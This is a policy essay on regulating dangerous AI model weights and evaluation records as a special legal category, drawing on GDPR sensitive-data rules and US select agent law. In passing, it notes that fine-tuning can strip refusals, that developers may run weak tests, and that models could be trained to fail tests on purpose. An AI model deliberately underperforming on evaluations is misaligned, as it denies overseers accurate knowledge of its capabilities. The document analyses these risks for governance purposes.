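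Even a clearly defined category may expand after a legislature creates it. Tech Policy Press' *The Expanding Scope of "Sensitive Data" Across US State Privacy Laws* finds that new laws in 14 states have widened the definition of sensitive data since 2018. Each addition probably seemed reasonable to the people who made it. A category that began with attack methods could similarly grow to include test scores after one alarming news story, and a developer would have little reason to object.

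### Who has to justify what

Article 9 puts the burden of proof on the holder. A company that keeps a list of diagnoses must show that it was allowed to keep it, and a patient doesn't have to show that the list harmed her. This is fair, since the company knows what it holds and why, and the patient may not know that the list exists.

The same reasoning works well for the developer of a closed model, which has the weights, the test results and the staff to interpret them, but it works badly once the weights are public. A university that downloads an open model cannot afford to repeat the developer's biological tests, and a criminal will ignore the question. If lawmakers want someone to justify the release of weights, they have to ask the developer before publication.

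Copying Article 9 would misplace the burden of justification for evaluation records. If sharing were banned unless an exception applied, developers would have to justify disclosure, and those with bad results would have an incentive not to try. It would make more sense to require a reason for sharing an attack method or withholding a score.

### When ordinary data reveals sensitive facts

Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls the sensitive-data approach "a dead end". He considers the categories arbitrary and many of their borders hopelessly blurred, but his main objection is that sensitive facts can be inferred from other data. A shop can often guess that a customer is pregnant from what she buys, and software is making such guesses better. If the law protects only the medical record, the shop can evade it by guessing. If the law also protects any data that supports such a guess,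 nearly all personal data becomes sensitive and, Solove argues, most organisations are already breaking the law.

Ohm replies that the same thing has happened to the concept of personal data. A list of film ratings without names may identify someone when combined with other lists, yet privacy law has not collapsed, because lawmakers distinguish data that identifies a person from data that somebody could use to do so. He proposes similar degrees for sensitive data. Information should not count as sensitive just because someone could in theory infer something sensitive from it, and regulators or researchers could publish lists of the inferences that have become practical.

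Ohm's reply shows that lawmakers can manage the problem, but not that they have chosen the right categories. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership notes that many American laws treat a person's location as sensitive while the GDPR does not, and the GDPR protects philosophical beliefs, which American laws mostly leave out.

A version of Solove's problem applies to weights, because dangerous abilities develop from ordinary ones. By Anthropic's account, the request behind the Fable 5 dispute was to find and fix flaws in software, which is ordinary programming work. If the law covered only weights that give dangerous answers on request, a developer could avoid it by training the model to refuse. Extending the law to any weights that could be made dangerous with enough work would cover every capable model.

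Under the GDPR, a person counts as identifiable only through means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. A law on weights could usefully set a similar test, based on what somebody could get out of a model with a realistic amount of prompting, tools and further training. The result would change as methods improved, as it already does for identifiability.

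The GDPR also distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. If a clinic replaces its patients' names with code numbers and keeps the key, the clinic still holds personal data. The records are anonymous only if nobody can reasonably link them to the patients. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is more like pseudonymisation, because a little fine-tuning can restore the capabilities that the refusals hide. A model that never learned the dangerous material is closer to anonymous data. Lawmakers could use this distinction to decide which safety measures should exempt a model from special duties.

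But part of Ohm's reply fails for open weights. He points out that a company can control whether the law covers it, for example by not combining two datasets. A developer that has published its weights cannot control who trains them further, and neither can the next person who receives them.

The same kind of inference is possible with evaluation records, sometimes by subtraction. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks in ten groups of ten. It publishes the total score, 55, and the scores for nine groups, which add up to 46. It withholds the tenth score, for attacks on industrial equipment, because it worries about attracting attackers. Anyone can work out that the missing score is 9 out of 10.

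Statistics offices have the same problem when they publish tables about small towns, and they often withhold a second figure so that readers cannot work out the first. A developer could do that too, or it could publish the ten groups and accept the consequences. Publishing would usually be better for the public. Withholding a second figure does not help if someone else's report on the same model includes it.

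### Regulating what people do with data

Critics would instead regulate according to risk. Solove wants protections in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using or passing on data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership wants lawmakers to focus on "sensitive uses". Lawmakers could still label some data as probably sensitive, but an organisation could overturn that label with a risk assessment and suitable safeguards.

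The centre's best example is a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. To find out whether the system turns down too many people from one ethnic group, someone has to know the applicants' ethnicity. A strict ban on using that data would protect applicants from a prejudiced bank manager but leave them exposed to bias in the AI system. In another example, a self-driving car has to recognise that a pedestrian is in a wheelchair. That is arguably health data, and the car cannot get the pedestrian's consent before processing it.

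The centre belongs to a law firm, and its funders include more than 85 companies, many of which would save money if its proposals were adopted. The mortgage example is still convincing, but the proposal that an organisation should assess its own risks calls for caution, because the organisation that wants to use the data would decide whether the stricter rules applied.

Regulating uses suits closed models quite well, because the developer sees the requests, but it does not suit weights that somebody has downloaded or stolen. If a bank misuses ethnic data, its customers may complain, and regulators can find it and revoke its licence. A criminal group running a stolen model has no known address, licence or customers, and the first evidence of misuse may be an attack that disables a hospital's computers. If harmful use can't be detected in time to prevent the damage, the law has to regulate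 who holds the weights.

Solove's argument concerns risk as well as use, and he objects to rules based only on the nature of the data. A threshold of 10^26 training operations is a rule of that kind, since it treats two models alike even if only one can break into a server. A category based on tested abilities is much closer to what Solove recommends, because it depends on what a model can do when someone runs it. His criticism is therefore more a reason to choose a good trigger for the category than a reason to have no category.

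The mortgage example has a close parallel in AI safety, where evaluators need dangerous material to test for danger, such as a version of the model without safeguards or a list of correct answers about pathogens. Banning this material without an exception for testing would leave the public less safe. The centre criticised the EU's AI Act, as it stood in 2025, for letting only some companies use sensitive data to look for bias, and for requiring them to delete the data once they had corrected the problem, since bias can return. Safety testers also need to keep their material, because they may have to repeat a test on a later model.

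Purpose and recipient matter more for evaluation records than for weights. A rule could give regulators and software maintainers access to a transcript and allow them to use it only for oversight and repairs. No one can enforce such a limit once a document is published, so the decision to publish still has to depend on what the document contains.

### No data subject

Much of the GDPR depends on a data subject, the person the data describes. That person can consent, ask for a copy, correct mistakes, demand deletion and complain to a regulator. Campaign groups and lawyers help, so enforcement doesn't rely entirely on officials.

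A dangerous ability has no data subject. If a model could help someone poison a city's water, everyone who drinks it would be at risk, and none of them could consent for the others. A right to deletion would be useless too, because the model contains nothing about them for a developer to remove. A special category for weights would therefore have neither consent, the most important exception in Article 9, nor data subjects, who do much to enforce that article. The American and Chinese rules are better precedents in this respect, because they don't let individuals waive the protection and they leave enforcement to the state.

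The drawback of that solution is that if only officials can enforce a duty to guard weights, a government that wants its national champion to move quickly can choose not to enforce it. By contrast, an individual who thinks a company has misused her medical data can start a case even if the regulator is busy or friendly with the company. Evidence for outsiders therefore matters more in the case of weights, and it would have to come from the evaluation records.

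Some evaluation records do have data subjects. If novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, the record contains their names, mistakes and perhaps health information, and they have the usual rights over that data. Their interests differ from the public's, however. A volunteer may not want anyone to learn that he contaminated every sample, while a scientist checking the test needs to know how many people did. Removing his name usually solves this, but it doesn't make a dangerous answer key in the same folder any safer.

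### Whether weights are already personal data

Data-protection law may apply to some weights without any new category, because models memorise some of their training data. If a web page about a named patient appears often enough in that data, a model given the page's opening words may reproduce the patient's diagnosis. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that all large language models memorise to some extent, and that a model which has memorised data about identifiable people remains subject to the GDPR after training.

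The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information disagrees. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains that training records statistical patterns in text, and the model calculates each answer anew from those patterns rather than retrieving a stored passage. On this view, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, people can request access, correction or deletion only in connection with an AI system's inputs and outputs.

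Five months later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* quotes its conclusion that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Authorities have to examine each model. According to PPC Land's *European data watchdog clarifies privacy rules for artificial intelligence models*, a model is anonymous only if the likelihoods of extracting personal data from it directly and of obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant.

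The board's view is more convincing, and the Munich court's comparison of a model to a JPEG file supports it, although that was a copyright case. A JPEG of a face isn't anonymous just because a program has to reconstruct the image. But the Hamburg authority is right that a model doesn't store its training data as a set of records. Most people who appear once on an obscure website have probably left nothing in the weights that anyone could extract. *Language models with and without personal data*, from the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position that fits these facts. It argues that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they appeared often, and that the right prompt can retrieve them.

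If Hamburg is right, the patient can demand that a chatbot stop revealing her diagnosis, and a filter on its answers may be enough. If the board is right, she may also have a claim about the weights, which a filter doesn't change. The board accepts that an authority could order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully. But a truly anonymous model falls outside the GDPR, even if its training broke the law.

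The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule includes the example of a chatbot that can reproduce the health data used to train it. If an American company knowingly licenses the chatbot to buyers covered by the rule, the department treats this as a forbidden sale of the data, even though the licence has no terms about data.

The EU may soon change its data protection rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in training data by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out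 of the model's answers and away from third parties. These changes are not law yet, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027.

*AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, calls the plan a "digital expropriation" because a related provision would generally let companies use personal data for AI without asking anyone. This criticism mainly concerns ordinary personal data, and the exception for sensitive data is narrower. The exception would also be much easier to use for closed models, because publishing a model's weights gives third parties whatever the model has memorised.

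### Why this does not protect the public from misuse

If weights contain personal data, a theft of weights is also a personal data breach. At present, a company must report a breach to a data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A developer might therefore have to report a theft in Europe that it could keep quiet about in California. This would be a useful side effect of data protection law but not a dependable one, because the duty depends on what the thief might learn about the people in the training data rather than on what the thief might do with the model. According to KIberblick, the member states' proposal would require a company to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would allow 96 hours.

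Data protection law is the wrong tool for preventing attacks, because it applies based on whether a model contains personal data rather than on what the model can do. The GDPR may apply to the weights of a model that has memorised a patient's diagnosis but can barely write a working program. It would not apply to the weights of a model that can hack into a power station but learned only from text about invented people. The law's remedies wouldn't help either, since retraining the first model to forget the patient would leave its other abilities much as they were.

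The GDPR's security requirement has the same limit. Security must be appropriate to the risk to individuals, and for a few memorised biographies that might mean encryption and sensible passwords. That risk would not lead anyone to design protection against a foreign intelligence service. If a developer managed to remove every memorised detail about real people from its weights, the GDPR would not prevent it from publishing them, whatever else the model could do.

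## What a special category would have to specify

Data protection law does not depend on what a model can do, so a legislature that wanted to keep dangerous models away from attackers would have to create a separate legal category for them. The statute would have to specify which files it covers, what happens when somebody modifies a model, who may hold the data, and when the restrictions end. US law already sets such rules for dangerous pathogens, and researchers have recently proposed them for pathogen data.

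### Two templates from biology

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", which are bacteria, viruses and toxins that could severely threaten public health, such as the Ebola and smallpox viruses. *Select Agents and Toxins*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the rules, which are based on a 2002 law. A laboratory must register before it may possess a listed agent, and each person with access needs approval after a security check. The laboratory may send the agent only to another registered holder, and only with advance permission.

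Security requirements for biological agents increase with the danger. The most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, must be kept behind at least three barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. Staff who work unescorted with smallpox need a Top Secret clearance.

These rules control germs and toxins, not information. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five "biosecurity data levels" for data that could teach an AI model to predict or design dangerous viruses:

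| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use |
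| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than the known strains | Screening in advance |

The proposal relies on early evidence that a biological model's abilities depend on its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal later trained it further on such viruses, and its predictions improved. But other models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels mostly cover. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore present the levels as hypotheses that need testing.

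### Three ways to define coverage

The simplest definition counts the operations used in training. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second. The total is about 7×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. A developer can estimate this total before training starts, so security duties can apply from the first checkpoint. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold.

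Regulators may find the sum harder to check. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the difficulty of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones. A fixed number also goes out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, regulators should adjust the threshold and supplement it with capability tests, but the Commission had not committed to an update.

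Lawmakers could instead define coverage by measured capability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a method for the EU. Evaluators run many models on a set of existing tests. Because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a statistical technique can combine the scores into one number, giving more weight to the tests that best reflect this shared ability. The regulator compares that number with a reference model's score. To save effort, evaluators can skip the remaining tests for a model that does badly on individual ones.

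The study's example uses GPT-4o as the reference model. Many open-weight models are now better than GPT-4o, so a law that had set it as the reference in 2025 would now require companies to guard models no better than ones anyone can download. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, the reference model and the threshold every six months.

Their method measures general ability, because the AI Act's definition refers to the most advanced models. Averaging scores across abilities is a poor way to measure danger. A model that scores 90 on hacking, 30 on chemistry and 30 on biology averages 50, which is below a threshold of 60 even though the model is excellent at hacking. A special category should apply when any one dangerous ability crosses its own threshold.

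The third definition is official designation, in which an authority names a model. The NSA director does this under Executive Order 14409, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The select agent list works the same way. An authority can consider evidence that a formula does not cover. Designation suits germs because new ones are rare and scientists largely agree on what to call them. But new models appear every month, and each would be unprotected until an official acted.

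Designation also gives officials a lot of discretion. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board, outside the agency that funds the research, to write rules clear enough that similar cases get similar treatment. They criticise American research policy for making scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Their own levels use the same phrase, but they expect the board to replace it with named virus families, data types and quantities. An AI statute would likewise need someone to define a phrase such as "capable of serious cyberattacks" by naming the tests and the threshold scores.

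### The incentive to test less

If the legal status of the weights depends on an evaluation, the developer has a financial interest in the result. Suppose special status would cost a developer $50 million in security and delays, and the developer thinks a thorough test has a 40% chance of revealing a dangerous ability and a quick test has a 10% chance. The expected cost of special status is then $20 million with the thorough test and $5 million with the quick one, so the quick test saves $15 million on average. The developer can weaken a test without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer attempts or spending less time on the prompts.

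A legal duty to test would stop developers from skipping the test, but not from doing it badly. A presumption of danger helps more. Under the AI Act, a model above the threshold counts as a systemic risk unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise, and the duties apply in the meantime. The select agent rules treat weakened strains the same way. An untested model stays in the category, so the developer has a reason to test it. But the developer still benefits from a low score, so a presumption encourages testing without encouraging good elicitation.

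The most direct solution is to have someone other than the developer run the test. A regulator could assign an evaluator from an approved pool and pay it from a levy on all large developers, so that no evaluator's income depends on pleasing the developer it evaluates. Because there are few qualified evaluators, it would be practical to start with models above a compute threshold.

The law could also set a minimum testing effort, such as a number of attempts and a round of further training, and require a record complete enough for another team to repeat the test. Some questions should be private. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest private tests to keep the questions out of training data. Keeping questions private would also make it harder to train a model to fail on purpose.

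Another approach is to make the test result matter less. If every model above the compute threshold needed $40 million of basic security regardless of its score, only the remaining $10 million would depend on the score, and the quick test would save $3 million instead of $15 million. The law should also protect a developer that promptly reports an unexpected ability. It should punish a developer for skipping required steps, but not for honestly missing something that better methods reveal a year later.

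### Versions and derivatives

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, conclude that there is no objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one. Lawmakers have to choose a point that suits their purpose.

The EU has chosen a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, mainly for documentation. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), everything the original developer does to a model after its main training run counts as part of the same model. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. For a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, that means more than 10^26. This spares a shop that teaches a chatbot its product names from documenting the entire model.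 The rule is poor for security because, as Gomes objects, removing safeguards takes very little computing power.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the behaviour of the two versions instead, using either their scores on different abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers is more informative, because two versions may each get 80 questions out of 100 right but fail on a different 20. Even this comparison can miss a dangerous change. If a modified model answers 9,950 ordinary questions as before but now also answers 50 questions about weapons that it used to refuse, only 0.5% of its answers have changed. A safety law would therefore have to compare the versions on dangerous questions specifically.

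The select agent rules offer a better model. A genetically modified form of a listed germ stays on the list. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the evidence the laboratory should provide, including the mutations that weaken the strain, how often they reverse naturally, and how hard it would be to engineer the strain back to full strength. The strain stays under the rules until the government grants the request in writing. If anyone later restores its virulence, the rules apply again automatically.

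Most of this carries over to weights. Any file made from covered weights would have the same status, including checkpoints, updates, compressed copies, merged models and adapters. The holder could apply for an exclusion by showing that the dangerous ability is gone and that a realistic amount of further training does not restore it. A small, heavily reduced version might qualify, but a model that has only learned to refuse would not.

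Distilled models need a different rule because they contain none of the original weights. If they inherited the status automatically, the category would include a small customer-service model that had learned only polite phrasing from a dangerous one. The select agent rules define a toxin by what it is, whatever its origin or method of production, and the law could judge a distilled model by what it can do. Training on a large volume of a covered model's answers would be a good reason to require a test of the distilled model's capabilities.

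Whoever changes a model knows about the change first, so they should have to notify the regulator, which would then decide on any exclusion by a fixed deadline. This works among licensed holders but not for open weights, so the original developer has to test which capabilities inexpensive fine-tuning could bring out before publishing the weights.

### Who may hold the data

Under the select agent rules, a person has access to an agent if they possess it or could gain possession of it. A similar definition for weights would include engineers and cloud administrators who could copy the file, but not customers who only send questions. A laboratory's registration covers one location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. A licence to hold weights could follow the same pattern, although a frontier model in service would need a licence for many data centres.

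A laboratory has to count its stored agents after a theft or when a lead scientist leaves, and a missing vial shows up in the count. An inventory would not detect copied weights, because the original stays in place, so the law would have to rely on logs and limits on outgoing traffic. The rules also exempt small quantities of some toxins, but weights cannot have a similar exemption because one copy is enough to make any number of others.

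Licensing would be expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) found that after stricter rules were introduced in the early 2000s, the cost per published paper in American anthrax and Ebola research rose roughly two- to fivefold, although the field as a whole grew. Safety researchers outside the large companies would probably be the first to lose access to covered weights, so the law should subsidise their licence applications.

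For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose "trusted research environments", in which approved scientists send their programs to the data and only checked results leave. This suits evaluation records well. An answer key about pathogens could stay in such an environment, and an evaluator would submit a model's answers and get back a score.

Access can also depend on who requests it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) combines risk levels for the tools with criteria for judging whether a user is legitimate. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, sorts its material into three sets by risk and requires extra vetting for some access. Voluntary reporting tiers already work similarly. A statute would also have to let regulators and courts see the whole record without the developer's consent.

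Under the data-level proposal, scientists classify their data before they collect it. Evaluators should likewise classify each part of a record before the test. Nobody knows at that point whether the score will be embarrassing, so the developer has less reason to exaggerate how sensitive it is.

### When coverage ends

The government is supposed to review the select agent list every two years, as the title of the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) indicates, but revisions can take much longer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, five agents came off the list in January 2025, after a process that included a public notice in 2020. The same revision moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1, so reviews can also tighten the rules. If a list of protected models were revised at that pace, a company would still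 have to guard a model years after anyone could download an equivalent.

Coverage of weights should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after 12 months, unless the regulator shows with new tests that the model still has a dangerous ability that no open model matches. Without this requirement, agencies can renew orders out of habit, as they did with patent secrecy orders. If an open model matches that ability sooner, the developer should be able to apply at once for release from coverage.

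A developer should not be able to end its duties by publishing the weights, as it can under the EU's Code of Practice. Publishing covered weights would require permission, with the deadlines and court review that Vagle recommends.

When an evaluation record describes a weakness in a model, the restriction on that description should end once a fix has reached the versions people use. If old copies of an open model keep the weakness, the restriction should instead come up for review at a set date. The category should never cover scores and conclusions.

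A special category would need a faster way to lift restrictions in emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations helped the virus enter cells and evade antibodies. An exception for outbreaks is useful only if it takes effect within days. Similarly, if attackers are already using a flaw described in an evaluation record, the software's maintainers need the details immediately. The law should let the holder share them first and notify the regulator afterwards.

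Ordinary decisions need deadlines too. Committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists have found their decisions hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a guaranteed response time and an appeal to a neutral body. A six-month wait would use up most of a closed model's lead over open ones.

### The three definitions applied to four cases

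Four invented cases show where each definition goes wrong, assuming a compute threshold of 10^26 operations:

- A new closed model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, attacks industrial equipment better than any open model.
- An old checkpoint of another model took 1.5×10^26 operations, and open models now match all its dangerous abilities.
- A customer with a licensed copy of the new model has removed its refusals with a little fine-tuning.
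- A transcript from a biological evaluation contains 40 pages of failed attempts and one page of accurate, dangerous instructions.

| Case | Training compute | Measured capability | Official designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New closed model | Right from the start | Right after a good test, too little before it | Too little until an official acts |
| Old checkpoint | Too much, because the count never falls | Right if the threshold rises with open models, otherwise too much | Too much until an official removes it |
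| Fine-tuned derivative | Right if the count includes the original training, otherwise too little | Right if somebody tests the new version, otherwise too little | Too little if the order names only the original |
| Biological transcript | Too little if only weights count, too much if every record of a covered model counts | The same problem, because a model's score does not show what one page contains | Right if an official marks the one page, too much if the whole document |

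Training compute is the best criterion for coverage until a model has been tested, when measured capability becomes more useful. A sensible statute would therefore use compute to trigger the duties and test results to decide whether they continue. Designation would be for exceptions, such as a dangerous model trained with unusually little compute. The duties would still apply to some harmless models for the few weeks that testing takes.

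None of the three definitions suits the transcript, which needs a definition based on its content. The biosecurity data levels do not provide one. Their examples are mostly genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, so written instructions would probably fall into level 0. A statute would need a separate list for records, limited to items such as attack methods that still work and answer keys that explain how to make a weapon.

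### Extending existing law instead

The EU could get much of this for weights without a new category. Its rules already combine a presumption based on compute, a right to rebut that presumption, and designation. The one-third rule for modified models comes from non-binding guidelines, so the Commission could write a stricter rule for modifications that remove safeguards, although the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say on what the Act allows. The Code of Practice could also specify that comparisons with open models must concern dangerous abilities. Licensing everyone who holds the weights would require new legislation.

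American law would need larger changes. California could require reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, and Congress could restore an export control like ECCN 4E091. But an export rule would not stop a developer from giving its weights to a careless company within the United States. Regulators could not easily extend the select agent rules to weights, because those rules apply to organisms, toxins and genetic material. A federal duty on everyone who holds dangerous weights would need a new statute, whether or not Congress called it a special category.

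Amending existing laws is usually faster, and agencies with some experience would enforce the amended laws. Each law would keep its own purpose, so a mistake in one definition would not spread to the others. The disadvantage is inconsistency. The model trained with 7×10^25 operations would have security duties in Europe and none under California's law, and every statute would need its own rules on derivatives and expiry. Congress or the EU could reduce this problem by defining the tests, the inheritance rule and the expiry date once and having the security, reporting and export laws refer to them.

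For evaluation records, amending existing law looks clearly better than creating a special category. With a sentence or two, a legislature can extend an existing security duty to cover answer keys and working attack methods, without restricting the rest of the record.
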